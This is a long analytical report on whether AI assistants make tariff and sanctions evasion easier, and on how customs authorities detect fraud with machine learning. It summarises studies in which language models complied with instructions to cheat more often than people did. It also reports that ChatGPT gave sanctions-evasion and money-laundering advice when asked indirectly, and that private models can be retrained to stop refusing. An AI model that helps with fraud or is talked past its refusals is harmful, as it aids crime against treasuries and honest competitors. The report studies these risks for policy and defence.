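Cheaper preparation raises the break-even chance by almost 27 percentage points for the small shipment. It has little effect for the large one, because the $15,000 preparation cost was already small compared with the duty.

The formula also gives the smallest duty saving that makes a fraud worth attempting, which is C ÷ (1 − 3p). If p is 10% and preparation costs $15,000, the minimum is about $21,400. If preparation costs $1,000, it falls to about $1,400, which is the duty saved on a shipment worth roughly $4,100.

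One weakness of the result is that an assistant can't remove all of C, because part of it pays for freight and middlemen. If only $6,000 of the $15,000 pays for advice and paperwork and an assistant eliminates that part, the break-even chance for the small shipment rises to 16.2%, about half what it would be if the whole cost disappeared.

The size of the scheme also matters more than the size of the shipment. An importer who pays $15,000 once and then sends 20 small shipments has spent $750 on each, so the break-even chance is already 31.9%. The calculation changes most for occasional importers, who can't spread the cost.

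A higher break-even chance of being caught leads to more fraud only if the real chance lies between the old break-even figure and the new one. If the real chance is 1%, the small shipment was already worth the risk at $15,000, and something other than cost has been stopping the importer. If it is 40%, evasion isn't worth the risk at either cost.

Even a large rise in small-scale fraud might lose the government little money. Suppose that 1% of the 450,000 active importers began evading tariffs and each avoided $17,500 a year. The loss would be about $79 million, or 0.3% of the White House's $26 billion central estimate for rerouted goods. But enforcers would have 4,500 more evaders to find, each owing at most $52,500 in treble damages. Few prosecutors would take on a case of that size, so these small importers' chance of being caught would probably stay low.

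### Experiments on delegated cheating

The best evidence concerns willing people and comes from a laboratory. Nils Köbis, Zoe Rahwan and colleagues ran 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants and published them in *Nature* in 2025. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* summarizes the results. In the main task, participants saw the result of a die roll and earned more money for reporting higher numbers. Some reported the number themselves, and others had a machine do it.

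| Who reported the number | Participants who stayed honest |
|---|---|
| The participant | 95% |
| A machine following rules that the participant wrote | About 75% |
| A machine trained on examples that the participant chose | About half |
| A machine with a goal that the participant set | 12% to 16% |

In the last version, participants only set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", so nobody had to tell the machine to lie. An importer who asks an assistant for the lowest duty, without mentioning a false code, gives a similar instruction. If delegation makes people more comfortable with cheating, it weakens a moral deterrent that the break-even formula leaves out. That could affect large importers as much as small ones.

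The researchers also gave the same written instructions to people and to language models, and the people could earn a bonus for doing what the instructions intended. When asked to cheat as much as possible on the die roll, 42% of the people complied, compared with 93% for OpenAI's GPT-4. In a tax game, where cheating meant misreporting income, the figures were 26% and 61%. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 also complied more often than people did.

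The tax game is the better comparison for customs, since taxpayers and importers both declare their own figures. At a compliance rate of 26%, an evader who asked people at random would get almost three refusals, on average, before the first yes, and each person who refused would be a possible witness. Real evaders ask people they already trust, so they probably get fewer refusals. But when an assistant refuses, there is no witness, and the evader can try again.

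These results apply only imperfectly to customs fraud. Someone who lies about a die roll for a small payment isn't risking 20 years in prison, and the developers have since replaced the models. Of the guardrails the researchers tested, the most effective was a user instruction that explicitly forbade cheating in that task. An evader won't write such an instruction, but a company that gives its staff an assistant for customs work can.

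### ChatGPT's advice on sanctions in 2024

The Norwegian company Strise ran two tests on ChatGPT in 2024. In one, ChatGPT gave advice on laundering money across borders, and in the other it listed ways for businesses to evade sanctions, according to Cooban's CNN story *ChatGPT can be tricked into telling people how to commit crimes*. Strise got around the model's blocks by asking indirectly. When CNN asked directly how a US exporter could evade sanctions on Russia, ChatGPT refused.

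Strise sells software that helps banks catch this kind of crime, so it had a commercial interest in the result. Its tests are also weak evidence about cost. Cooban reports no comparison with what an ordinary web search would have found, and no check on whether the advice would have worked. Evaders can get a list of methods without AI, since the Trade Fraud Task Force publishes one with examples. Help tailored to a particular company's goods and suppliers would be more useful to an evader, and a test of that would be more informative.

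OpenAI has replaced its models many times since the Strise tests, so those results are mostly of historical interest. The IAPS test of Claude Opus 4.8 on export-control codes is newer, but it measured whether the model could classify goods, not whether it would help someone misclassify them.

### North Korea's remote workers

The best-documented use of AI to evade sanctions involves labor rather than goods. North Korea has placed thousands of its nationals in remote IT jobs with foreign companies that don't know whom they are hiring. Arnold, drawing partly on a January 2025 Google report about misuse of its own AI models, says these workers used AI to write résumés and cover letters, build online personas and disguise their faces in live video interviews. *AI and Cyber-Enabled Tools Are Changing Sanctions Compliance Risks* (Shaheen, Connor and colleagues, 2026), a law firm's alert to clients,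 reports that in March 2026 the US Treasury sanctioned six people and two entities for facilitating such schemes.

These cases support the second premise. The workers used AI to produce good English and a credible work history, which they would otherwise have had to learn, buy or borrow. But the schemes still needed accomplices in the United States. A court sent one American to prison for helping the workers get jobs at 309 companies. In April 2026 the Justice Department announced sentences for two more, in a scheme that earned North Korea over $5 million.

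Tariff evasion should be harder to automate than fraud by remote workers, who deliver code over the internet, because an importer has to bring a container through a port.

### Forged trade documents

Arnold's claims about trade are broader than this evidence. The study concludes that generative AI can mass-produce convincing fraudulent documents and could overwhelm checks that are still largely manual. It rests on interviews with experts, official reports and other literature, and its forecasts assume that AI use will keep rising. Its examples of false trade papers, none of which involves AI, are Soviet shipping documents from the 1970s, mislabeled Iranian cargo and fake registrations for North Korean ships. Arnold writes only that AI "could feasibly" make misclassifying goods under customs codes more efficient, and expects evaders to still need intermediaries.

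Arnold had made a stronger claim in *Beware the Robots*, a 2025 RUSI commentary, writing that AI-enabled sanctions evasion "is here". The commentary criticizes the Financial Action Task Force, which sets global standards against money laundering, for calling the subject "too nascent to draw conclusions". For customs documents, the Task Force's more cautious view fits the evidence better.

Shaheen and colleagues list ways AI may help people evade sanctions, including by misclassifying goods, but the list is weaker evidence than it looks. According to a note under it, they got the list by asking AI, so it may only repeat what analysts like Arnold have already published.

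Companies that sell document checks also describe a growing threat. Resistant AI's *How to spot fake certificates of origin* reports that some forgers advertise to exporters on social media and that new image generators make their work easier. Windward warns that AI can fabricate paperwork at scale. Both companies have a commercial interest in the warning, though that doesn't make it wrong. Trade Treasury Payments' *Retrospection on enforcement and regulatory developments* treats AI-forged invoices and bills of lading as a new risk in 2025, and adds that documents can look suspicious by being "too perfect".

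The most concrete estimate of the work AI could save comes from payment fraud, in which criminals send a company a false bill. In *How to spot a fake AI-generated invoice* (2026), published by the British accountancy body ICAEW, the lawyer Arun Chauhan says that someone using AI could take 10 minutes to fabricate an email thread agreeing a price. CBP might ask an importer for much the same evidence to support a low declared value, so faking an answer to such a request probably takes much less work than it used to.

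Forgers still have trouble with checks against outside records. *How fake documents can exploit gaps in trade finance*, from the transport insurer TT Club, describes a forged set of shipping papers for cargo that did not exist. The set included an insurance certificate, a certificate of origin and a surveyor's report. The banks found that the named insurer had been dissolved three years earlier, and they stopped before issuing any credit. AI may make such mistakes rarer, but it can't add a policy to a real insurer's records.

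Ian Pay of ICAEW says electronic invoicing, in which the seller's system sends the invoice directly to the buyer's, would almost eliminate AI-generated fake invoices. It would do much less to prevent undervaluation, because a supplier who agrees to a false price can put that price on an electronic invoice.

### No customs case with proven AI use

No known customs case involves proven use of AI. The importers, brokers and executives in the cases described so far relied on suppliers, employees and shell companies.

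This is only weak evidence that evaders aren't using AI. Cases take years to reach court, and much of the conduct in the recent settlements ended before capable assistants existed. A scheme that began in 2025 might not surface until the end of the decade. Prosecutors also have little reason to establish whether someone used AI to draft a false invoice, since the offense is the same either way. The first proven case may therefore come from a chat log that investigators happen to find on a seized computer.

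### Goods, money and accomplices

Skeptics can argue that advice and paperwork were never the main obstacle to fraud, because inspectors can still examine the goods. CBP once seized more than 1,000 pounds of "chicken lollipops", a banned pet treat, from a shipment declared as men's sweaters. Better documents would not have helped once an officer opened the boxes.

Money is a similar problem because undervaluation still leaves a payment trail, and an assistant can't open a bank account or persuade the supplier to take part.

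The government can also raise the costs that an assistant doesn't affect, as Executive Order 14411 aims to do through its bond and asset requirements. If the new rules added $5,000 to the cost of the small fraud in the table, raising C from $1,000 to $6,000, the break-even chance would fall from 31.4% to 21.9%. That would reverse about a third of the rise caused by AI.

This reply is strongest for origin laundering, which may need a foreign factory or warehouse. It is weaker for undervaluation, where the goods can match their description, and weakest for false drawback claims.

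### Evasion services are already cheap

Small importers can already buy evasion without preparing anything themselves. ABS News Service's *Tariff Evasion Rises as Importers Slash Declared Values to Cut Costs* (2026) reprints a New York Times report about Katie, who runs a six-person stationery and gift company in Florida and faced a $190,000 tariff bill in 2025. Her Chinese suppliers offered her delivered-duty-paid terms at a flat fee. For a shipment of throw pillows worth $9,504, the fee was $3,058, including tariffs, which saved her a third of the $4,563 it would have cost to import the pillows herself.

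Katie never sees the customs paperwork and doesn't know how much duty the supplier pays. The supplier may be declaring an honest value, but the freight executives and lawyers the Times interviewed think many of these offers are fraudulent. Some sellers promise savings of 40% to 50%, according to ThePrint.

If the offer is dishonest, the buyer already has almost nothing to prepare, so an assistant can save them little work. The service also provides an accomplice at the factory, an importer of record who takes the liability, and distance from the lie, none of which an assistant can provide. That distance resembles what participants in the delegation experiments got from a machine. Assistants may do more for the sellers of these services, who write to customers in a foreign language and manage many companies at once.

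The trade data suggest that evasion rose steeply without needing much help from AI. The average declared value of goods in a 20-foot container from China fell by nearly 40% between January 2025 and February 2026, while the value from other countries barely moved. Brad Setser, an economist at the Council on Foreign Relations, attributes part of the fall to China selling fewer expensive electronics to the United States. William George of ImportGenius, the company that compiled the figures, replies that too few electronics travel by sea to explain much of the fall. Higher duties are enough to explain most of the rest, because they increased the savings from understating a shipment's value. One of the mattress executives interviewed had seen competitors declare prices 10 or 20 times below the normal cost, which takes no sophistication.

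### Refusals and records

The major assistants refuse at least some requests for help with fraud, but an evader can look for a model that doesn't. Arnold mentions a language model, sold for $200, that helps criminals with phishing emails and ransomware, and anyone with the right hardware can run a downloadable model privately. Finding and running such a model takes time and some skill, which adds to C. Refusals should therefore most deter occasional small importers, for whom easier preparation also makes the biggest difference.

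Refusals prevent fraud only if the request looks dishonest. Someone who asks for an invoice at a stated price gives an assistant no sign that the price is false, and an honest importer would ask in the same words.

Importers and brokers already have to keep entry records for five years, and a company that uses a hosted assistant may also have a log of its questions. A log in which an importer first describes the goods correctly and then asks for a different description would be better evidence of knowledge than most prosecutors get. The risk of leaving such a log offsets some of what an evader gains from having one fewer human witness, unless the evader runs the model privately.

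### Cheaper compliance and cheaper complaints

The same help also makes it cheaper to obey the law. Many wrong declarations are mistakes by companies that can't afford advice, and an assistant that explains the legal notes should prevent some of them.

An AI assistant could also help small importers avoid tariffs lawfully. The Times report describes a $20 toy for which $14 of the price comes from a famous brand. A company that can properly separate the brand's value pays duty on only the remaining $6, so at a 28% rate the duty falls from $5.60 to $1.68. Mostly large multinationals use such methods because the details are difficult, such as which license fees the law adds back to the dutiable value. An assistant could explain these details to a company like Katie's, though a mistake could turn lawful avoidance into undervaluation.

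Lawful savings reduce the reward for cheating. Suppose the small importer with $17,500 at stake could legally avoid $7,000 of it. With a preparation cost of $1,000 and a 10% chance of being caught, the expected profit from evading the rest of the duty would be $6,350, compared with $11,250 from evading all of it. That is a drop of almost half, although the chance of being caught at which evasion stops being profitable hardly changes.

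Honest companies could also use assistants to report competitors they suspect of fraud. Bradley Handelman, who runs a bowling equipment company in Illinois, told the Times that public records show his rivals using incorrect tariff numbers. Turning such records into an allegation that CBP can act on takes expertise and paperwork, the two things an assistant helps with most. More and better allegations would make fraud more likely to be caught, if CBP has enough staff to investigate them.

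## What an assistant may help with, and who is liable

Lawful planning and fraud often begin with the same question about how to pay less duty. An importer who asks it may go on to restructure a purchase lawfully or to falsify an invoice, and the assistant has only the user's word about the goods. A developer therefore can't keep its assistant out of tariff evasion by having it refuse customs questions.

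### Four requests

| Request | Honest reason to ask | Fact that changes the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Explain the first-sale rule | The rule is lawful and its conditions are difficult | The user adds that the middleman exists only on paper |
| Find the lowest-duty code that truly fits | Two codes can both be defensible | The user asks for a description that suits the code instead of the goods |
| Draft a second invoice at a lower price | The seller has granted a discount or corrected a mistake | The buyer will still pay the higher price |
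| Write a statement of Vietnamese origin, after saying that a Chinese factory made the goods | Later work in Vietnam may have changed the origin | The user describes no such work |

An assistant should explain the first-sale rule in full. Courts and law firms publish it, and an importer who doesn't know its conditions is more likely to break them. If the user then mentions that the middleman is a shell, the assistant should say that a first-sale claim would be false and decline to help prepare it.

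The request for the lowest-duty code is fair as worded, and a good reply would include the arguments against using that code. It becomes a request for help with fraud if a user says the drums hold honey, sees the duty, and then asks for wording that would pass the honey off as syrup.

A request for a second invoice at a lower price is harder to judge, because sellers often reissue invoices. It depends on whether the lower price replaces the higher one. The New York garment importers paid both of their invoices and showed the government only one. An assistant can't see payments, but it can ask which price the buyer will pay, since anyone drafting an invoice needs to know that.

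A user who wants a Vietnamese origin statement for Chinese goods is usually asking for a false document. But some users mean only that the parts are Chinese, and then the assistant should explain substantial transformation and ask what the Vietnamese factory did. If the factory only changed the labels, the assistant should refuse to write the statement.

### Intent, known falsity and deception

An assistant that treated the wish to pay less duty as a warning sign would refuse most honest importers. The intent that matters is to deceive customs. Users seldom state this intent, but they sometimes contradict themselves within a conversation. Checking whether the user knows a claim is false is therefore more practical, because the assistant only has to compare two things the user has written.

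A false document may also deceive no one. For example, a company that trains customs staff might want a sample invoice with a false price. An assistant can write one and mark it as a specimen, which leaves it just as useful for training but much less useful to an evader.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, also makes help depend on what the user reveals. An assistant should refuse a user who indicates illicit intent, even if it would give someone else the same information. For example, a model may calculate the volume of a spherical bomb for a user who merely asks, but not for one who wants help building it. If the intent is unclear, the assistant should normally assume good intent and help, and it should never ask about intent to decide whether to refuse. Asking which price the buyer will pay seems to fit that rule, since the invoice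 would be wrong without the answer.

OpenAI revised the document in August 2026. The main changes concern teenagers, false premises and the limits of models, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026).

### When refusing does more harm than good

A simple formula shows what a policy of refusing a particular request depends on. Let q be the share of people sending the request who plan a fraud, h the loss from each fraud, d the chance that a refusal stops it, and b the value of the help to an honest user. Refusing does more good than harm if

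q × d × h > (1 − q) × b

Suppose that h is $17,500, the duty at stake in the earlier small-importer example. Suppose also that a refusal stops one dishonest user in five and that help is worth $500 to an honest user. Refusing is then worthwhile only if more than 12.5% of the people asking are dishonest. The dishonest share is probably well below that for questions about the first-sale rule, and far above it for requests for an origin statement that contradicts the user's own account. If a refusal stops only one dishonest user in twenty, because the rest turn to another model, the threshold rises to about 36%.

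These numbers are invented, and the formula leaves out some harms of refusing needlessly and of helping too much. Needless refusals hurt small importers most, since they can't easily ask a lawyer instead, and may push some of them toward flat-fee delivery services, where a stranger files the papers. Too much help may make cheating feel more acceptable, as the die-roll experiments suggest.

### What the developers' rules forbid

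Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) and Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) all forbid fraud, but none mentions sanctions evasion. OpenAI's current version took effect on November 20, 2026.

| Developer | Fraud | Forged documents | Sanctions evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Bans content for fraudulent schemes | Bans falsified documents, including government documents and financial records | No specific rule, but bans breaking applicable law and evading export controls on weapons |
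| OpenAI | Bans deceit and fraud | No specific rule | No specific rule, but bans illicit activities |
| Google | Bans frauds and other deceptive actions | No specific rule | No specific rule, but bans facilitating violations of law |

The lack of rules on forgery matters little, because a ban on fraud covers false invoices. The general wording applies less clearly to sanctions. Anthropic's catch-all rule covers laws "in your jurisdiction", and a Turkish trader may break no Turkish law by reselling European machine tools to Russia. But if the trader lies to the European seller about the destination, the bans on fraud and deceit apply.

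Anthropic monitors use of its products and can warn users, limit their access or close their accounts. It also trains its models on a longer statement of values, *Claude's Constitution* (2026). For requests that might do harm, *Claude's Constitution* relies largely on the model to weigh benefits against harms. This suits customs questions better than a list of banned topics would, but it makes the model's response harder to predict. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* acknowledges that the model's outputs may not always match the document.

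### Tests of whether models follow the rules

*SpecEval* (2025) addresses the question most directly. It audits whether models follow their developers' published behavior rules. It uses models as judges, so its results depend partly on how accurately those models apply the rules.

Other tests measure whether models help with crime, regardless of their developers' rules. *Large Language Models' Complicit Responses to Illicit Instructions across Socio-Legal Contexts* (2025) uses 5,747 illicit instructions covering 269 types of offense. Tseng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LJ-Bench*, tested models on 76 types of crime and found them more susceptible to attacks that would harm society than to those that would directly harm individuals. Customs fraud mainly hurts the treasury and honest competitors, so models may be less likely to refuse to help with it than with crimes that have an obvious victim.

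Two finance test sets come closer to covering trade. *FinSafetyBench* (2026) includes fraud and tax evasion. The 989 prompts in *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services* (2026) include 29 on each of sanctions evasion, documentary fraud and trade mispricing. Customs has no separate category, and 29 prompts per category is a small sample. If a model refused 26 of them, its measured refusal rate would be 90%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 73% to 98%.

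A test with only illicit requests also can't detect needless refusals, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. A good customs test would use matched pairs, such as two requests to reissue an invoice, only one of which mentions that the buyer will still pay the old price.

### Models that users run themselves

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers learned in training, which lets users run private copies. Usage rules may still apply as license terms, but the developer cannot monitor conversations with these copies or cut off a user's access.

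This is a serious limit because models can't enforce such rules alone. OpenAI relies on safeguards outside the model to address much misuse, including scams, reasoning that the harm depends on how people use the text afterwards. A private copy lacks those safeguards. It may still refuse openly dishonest requests, but a skilled user can retrain it to stop refusing. Companies that host downloadable models for others can impose their own rules, but the rules affect determined evaders least.

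### Reasonable care when the adviser is a machine

U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Customs business and broker rules; HTSUS classification recommendations; disclaimers* (2022) lists several ways for an importer to show reasonable care, such as asking CBP for a ruling, consulting a broker, customs consultant, accountant or lawyer, or relying on employees with experience of customs law. But the *Golden Ship* case established that even expert advice is not an automatic defense.

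The 2022 ruling concerned Hampton Products, a supplier of packaged consumer goods whose retail customers asked it for tariff codes. CBP decided that a customer would not establish reasonable care just by relying on those codes, because Hampton was neither a broker nor a qualified consultant. An AI assistant is also neither, so the same reasoning should apply to an importer who copies a code from an assistant.

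Using an assistant is not careless in itself. An importer who has an experienced employee check the assistant's reasoning against the legal notes has a good defense. CBP's checklist also covers whether importers gave their expert complete and accurate information, and an importer could fail on that point even if the assistant made no mistakes.

It is less clear how courts would treat importers if assistants became more accurate than brokers. Importers must take the care expected of a person in the same circumstances, so a court might accept reliance on a proven tool, or even fault an importer who ignored one. For now, the error rates in published tests make it hard for an importer to win by arguing that relying on an assistant was reasonable.

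Care offers less protection in sanctions cases because, as Shaheen and colleagues point out, the US Treasury can impose civil penalties without proving fault. An exporter that checked carefully could therefore still owe a penalty if its assistant failed to recognize a sanctioned buyer.

### When giving a tariff code requires a license

Only a licensed broker may conduct customs business for others. U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) counts classifying particular goods for someone else's entry as customs business once the code goes beyond six digits, because six digits are not enough to file an entry. CBP held that Hampton needed a license for giving longer codes, even though it included a disclaimer and its customers had compliance teams that checked the codes. In 2017, CBP had allowed an unlicensed company to prepare a database of codes for general reference, with a disclaimer referring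 users to a broker.

CBP applied the rule to an AI service on January 16, 2026. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *CBP Clarifies Limits for Importer Services Tech Platforms*, an unlicensed foreign online platform offered a tool that suggested codes from details such as a product's name, material and end use. CBP permitted suggestions of up to six digits. It did not permit eight- or ten-digit codes for customers who had hired a broker through the platform, because these would direct how the broker prepared the entry.

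The platform could also introduce importers to brokers, but it could not use scanning software to fill in entry forms. U.S. Customs and Border Protection had reached a similar conclusion in 2009 about an unlicensed contractor whose scanning software would have chosen the data for an entry.

*Even AI Needs a License* (Diaz and Pirson, 2026) concludes that AI "cannot replace U.S. brokers". This is too broad, because an importer that files its own entries needs no broker. The platform ruling doesn't settle whether a general-purpose assistant conducts customs business by giving such an importer a ten-digit code. A 2001 ruling required a license even if there was only a "possibility" that someone would use the information for an entry, which seems to cover the assistant. But the penalty is for people who conduct customs business intentionally, and a developer doesn't know which of its users' questions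 concern a real shipment.

The six-digit limit is odd for AI because it allows an unlicensed tool to choose the digits that take the most judgment but not the easier ones that follow. The tool also often can't identify the lowest duty, because US rates generally depend on the first eight digits.

AI developers add their own restrictions. OpenAI forbids customers to build tools that give others tailored advice requiring a license unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. A vendor that used OpenAI's models to sell ten-digit tariff codes without a broker would break OpenAI's rules as well as customs law. Anthropic requires a qualified person to review legal and tax advice to individuals, but it exempts general explanations and most business work that isn't about a specific individual, so advice to an import company is probably exempt.

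### One wrong filing with three causes

Suppose an importer owes $28,000 on a $100,000 shipment but files it under a duty-free code that an AI assistant supplied. Whatever the reason for the wrong code, the importer still owes the $28,000 and the entry summary looks the same.

| Cause | What happened | Likely fault | What the government could seek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model error | The importer described the goods fully, and an experienced employee checked the code and found it sound | Probably none | $28,000 |
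| Careless user | The importer left out the material and filed the first code it saw | Negligence, or worse if it ignored a warning | $28,000 and a penalty |
| User who steered the model | The importer described the goods truthfully, saw the duty and asked for a description that would avoid it | Fraud | $84,000 under the False Claims Act, further penalties and possibly criminal charges |

The careless user's liability could also rise to $84,000, because "knowingly" in the False Claims Act includes reckless disregard and deliberate ignorance. Overlooking one detail is ordinary negligence. An importer who keeps filing an assistant's codes after an audit has found many of them wrong is arguably reckless. An importer who tells an AI agent to minimize duty and not to flag doubtful codes looks deliberately ignorant, even without asking for a false code. The participants who set a dial to "maximize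 profit" could avoid telling the machine to lie, but the same arrangement would give an importer little legal protection.

Model error and steering by the user can also overlap. If a user asks, "This is a car part, isn't it?", a model may agree too readily. The user might have been checking an honest belief or trying to get the answer they wanted, and a single question isn't enough to tell which.

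### Chat logs as evidence

A chat log can distinguish these cases, and it can help the importer as much as the government. A log with a full description of the goods, the arguments for and against each code, and a note of who checked the answer would be good evidence of reasonable care. An importer should save the exchange at the time, because a later model may produce a different answer to the same question.

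Deleting a chat log is dangerous because, according to the Trade Fraud Task Force, concealing or destroying papers about imported goods to suppress evidence of fraud is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison. A court would probably have to decide whether a chat log counts as such a paper. The law firm Cooley's *White House Steps Up Trade Fraud Enforcement With AI* recommends that companies under investigation immediately preserve internal communications about their imports, and it would be sensible to include conversations with an assistant.

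Logs are least useful against an importer who lies consistently. One who describes the honey as syrup from the first message leaves a record that resembles an honest classification. A log also identifies an account, not necessarily the person typing. It may still reveal more than the importer expects, because conversations with an assistant are much less clearly privileged than conversations with a lawyer.

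### Whether a developer could be liable

No known ruling has held the developer of a general-purpose assistant liable for a false customs entry. But False Claims Act liability extends beyond importers to anyone who knowingly causes a violation, and federal criminal law punishes those who aid an offense, or willfully cause one, as if they had committed it. CBP can also penalize people who facilitate unlawful imports, according to the Trade Fraud Task Force.

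The main obstacle to holding a developer liable is showing that it knew. A company whose assistant drafts millions of documents doesn't ordinarily know that a particular invoice is false. The question is harder when a user tells the assistant that a Chinese factory made the goods and the assistant still writes a statement of Vietnamese origin. A broker whose clerk wrote that statement could hardly claim to have been unaware, but it is unsettled whether a court would treat what a user typed as something the developer knew. Developers also have no equivalent of a broker's duty to speak up about suspected errors and keep a record of the advice.

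The developer's best defense is that none of its employees read the conversation. That defense would weaken if its monitoring had flagged the account, an employee had reviewed it, and the developer had let the user continue. This gives developers a reason not to monitor users, since monitoring makes them more likely to learn things that could make them liable. Courts could reduce the problem by counting prompt action after a warning in the developer's favor.

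A specialist vendor faces a more immediate risk, because the license requirement applies even if every code is correct, and penalties apply per transaction. The developer of a downloadable model is further removed than either, since it never sees the request. Someone who retrained that model and advertised it as a way to evade customs would be much easier to prosecute, because the advertising would be evidence of knowledge.

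## Scoring declarations with machine learning

A customs authority sees the same few data fields whether a broker, an importer or an AI assistant fills in a declaration, and it can check very few of the goods. *GraphFC* (Singh, Tsai and colleagues, 2023) reports that about 40% of the 90 countries studied physically inspect less than 5% of transactions. Machine learning can help by scoring each declaration, so that officers start with the ones most likely to be false.

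### Finding 2,000 frauds among 100,000 declarations

Suppose that 100,000 declarations include 2,000 frauds and that officers can inspect 1,000. If they choose at random, they will find about 20 frauds.

Suppose 2,000 of 100,000 customs declarations are fraudulent, and a test catches 90% of the frauds and wrongly flags 5% of the honest declarations. It flags 1,800 frauds and 4,900 honest declarations, so only 27% of the 6,700 flagged declarations are fraudulent. The share is low because honest declarations outnumber frauds by 49 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces many false alarms. The test is still very useful, because officers who inspected 1,000 of the flagged declarations at random would find about 270 frauds, compared with about 20 if they chose at random from all declarations.

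A score does better by ranking the declarations, which lets officers work down from the top until they run out of time. Researchers usually judge a ranking by three measures:

- Precision is the share of inspected declarations that turn out to be false.
- Recall is the share of all false declarations that the inspections find.
- Revenue share is the portion of all recoverable duty that the inspections find.

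These figures mean little without the inspection rate. In the example, a perfect ranking would have a precision of 100% and a recall of 50% after 1,000 inspections. After 10,000, its recall would be 100% but its precision only 20%, because the example contains only 2,000 frauds.

A declaration that is less likely to be fraudulent can be more worth inspecting if it could hide more duty. Inspecting a declaration with a 90% chance of hiding $200 in duty is worth $180 on average, while inspecting one with a 20% chance of hiding $20,000 is worth $4,000. Zhou, in *Data mining in customs risk detection with cost-sensitive classification*, argues that models should also weigh their two kinds of error differently, because missing a false declaration can do more harm than wrongly suspecting a true one. False alarms still waste time, since an inspection can mean reading dozens of documents and searching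 hundreds of packages while an honest importer waits.

### Fixed rules and price tests

Most customs authorities still relied on fixed rules in 2020, according to *DATE* (Kim, Tsai and colleagues, 2020), a study of Nigerian imports. More than 90 countries used ASYCUDA, customs software designed by the United Nations, which lets officials write rules for choosing which shipments to inspect. One such rule could flag Chinese clothes and shoes declared below the "lowest acceptable price" that OLAF gave EU countries. Rules are easy to explain to an importer or a court, but each one reflects a fraud that somebody has already noticed, and officials have to keep updating them.

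A price-outlier test uses recent declarations to set the limit below which it flags a price. One common version takes the middle half of declared prices per kilogram under a tariff code and calculates the difference between the highest and lowest of them, called the interquartile range. The test flags any price more than 1.5 times that range below the bottom of the middle half. If the middle half of shirts have declared prices of $8 to $12 a kilogram, the range is $4 and the limit is $2, so the test flags shirts declared at $0.50.

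This test works badly for goods whose honest prices vary widely. If the middle half of prices runs from $6 to $14, the limit is below zero and no price can trigger it. Using the logarithms of prices avoids negative limits, but a wide spread still hides a lot of undervaluation. That may help explain why Javorcik and Narciso found that tariffs widened the gap between trade records most for differentiated goods. Widespread fraud also lowers the prices used to calculate the limit, a problem EU judges noted in the British clothing case. The test can also flag very low prices that are genuine.

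### Benford's law

Other tests check whether the digits of the declared values follow Benford's law, because invented numbers often don't. The law describes many collections of numbers that range from small to very large. Under it, the probability that a number starts with the digit d is log₁₀((d + 1) ÷ d), so about 30% of the numbers start with 1 and less than 5% start with 9.

Suppose a trader's 1,000 declared values started with each digit from 1 to 9 equally often. About 111 would start with 9, when Benford's law predicts about 46. The usual chi-square test squares the difference between the actual and expected counts for each digit, divides the result by the expected count, and adds up the nine results. The digit 9 alone would contribute about 93. If a trader's values follow the law, the total exceeds 15.5 only one time in 20.

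The test covers a trader's whole record, so it can reveal a habit of inventing values even if no single value stands out. But it suits only traders with many declarations of many different goods, because an honest company that imports one product at one price would fail it. Barabesi, Cerioli and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Robust inference under Benford's law* that the number of different goods should be at least a fifth of the number of transactions.

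A dishonest trader who knows about Benford's law may try to make invented values fit it, which is easiest for the first digit. Barabesi and colleagues therefore developed tests that also use the later digits, and applied them to traders whom investigators in an EU country were already examining. The first digits of the traders' declared values fitted the law, but the new tests flagged the values as highly suspicious. The researchers treat such a result as a reason for closer checks, not as proof of fabrication.

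### Learning from past inspections

Models trained on inspection results can combine many weak signals, but unlike price and digit tests, they require knowing which past declarations were false. A decision tree sorts declarations by a series of questions, such as whether a shipment weighs more than 100 kilograms and contains more than five items. Gradient boosting, the method used by the popular program XGBoost, builds many small trees in sequence, each correcting errors made by the earlier ones.

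Kim, Tsai and colleagues tested XGBoost and their own model, DATE, on 1.93 million Nigerian import declarations from 2013 to 2017. The inputs were ordinary fields such as the importer, broker, tariff code, country, weight, value and tax, and ratios calculated from them, such as value per kilogram and tax as a share of value. The inputs also included past fraud rates. For example, an importer counted as high-risk if its rate was among the highest 10%. Nigeria inspected almost every shipment, so nearly every declaration had an inspection result.

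DATE starts with gradient boosting and adds a neural network:

1. Gradient boosting builds 100 small trees. A declaration ends at one endpoint of each tree, which corresponds to a rule such as "over 100 kilograms and more than five items".
2. The network turns each of the declaration's 100 rules into a short list of numbers and learns which rules matter in combination.
3. It weights the rules according to the importer and the tariff code, since the same low price may be normal for one importer and suspicious for another.
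4. It predicts both the chance that the declaration is false and the extra duty an inspection would recover.

Training minimizes the sum of the model's error on fraud and its error on revenue, and a setting controls how much the revenue error counts. Customs authorities can use this setting to favor finding more frauds or finding more revenue.

The researchers trained the models on the earlier years and tested them on 276,440 declarations from 2017, of which 2.24% were false. This table shows the results if officers inspected 1% of the 2017 declarations.

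| How officers choose | Precision | Revenue share |
|---|---|---|
| At random (expected) | 2.2% | 1% |
| Highest declared value | 2.8% | 15.2% |
| Importers with the worst records | 11.4% | 4.4% |
| Isolation forest, which looks for unusual declarations | 5.6% | 14.3% |
| XGBoost | 90.0% | 24.6% |
| DATE, ranked by chance of fraud | 92.7% | 45.0% |
| DATE, ranked by predicted revenue | 82.3% | 49.3% |

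The study's abstract gives a precision of 92.7% and a revenue share of 49.3%, but no single ranking achieved both. XGBoost found nearly as many frauds as DATE, so DATE's main advantage was finding the more valuable ones. The isolation forest did poorly because most unusual goods are not fraudulent.

DATE's results at higher inspection rates, ranked by chance of fraud, show how quickly the returns fall.

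| Declarations inspected | Precision | Recall | Revenue share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92.7% | 41.3% | 45.0% |
| 2% | 80.8% | 72.1% | 67.1% |
| 5% | 38.8% | 86.5% | 84.4% |
| 10% | 20.2% | 90.3% | 89.0% |

Doubling the rate from 5% to 10% would mean about 13,800 more inspections and only about 240 more frauds.

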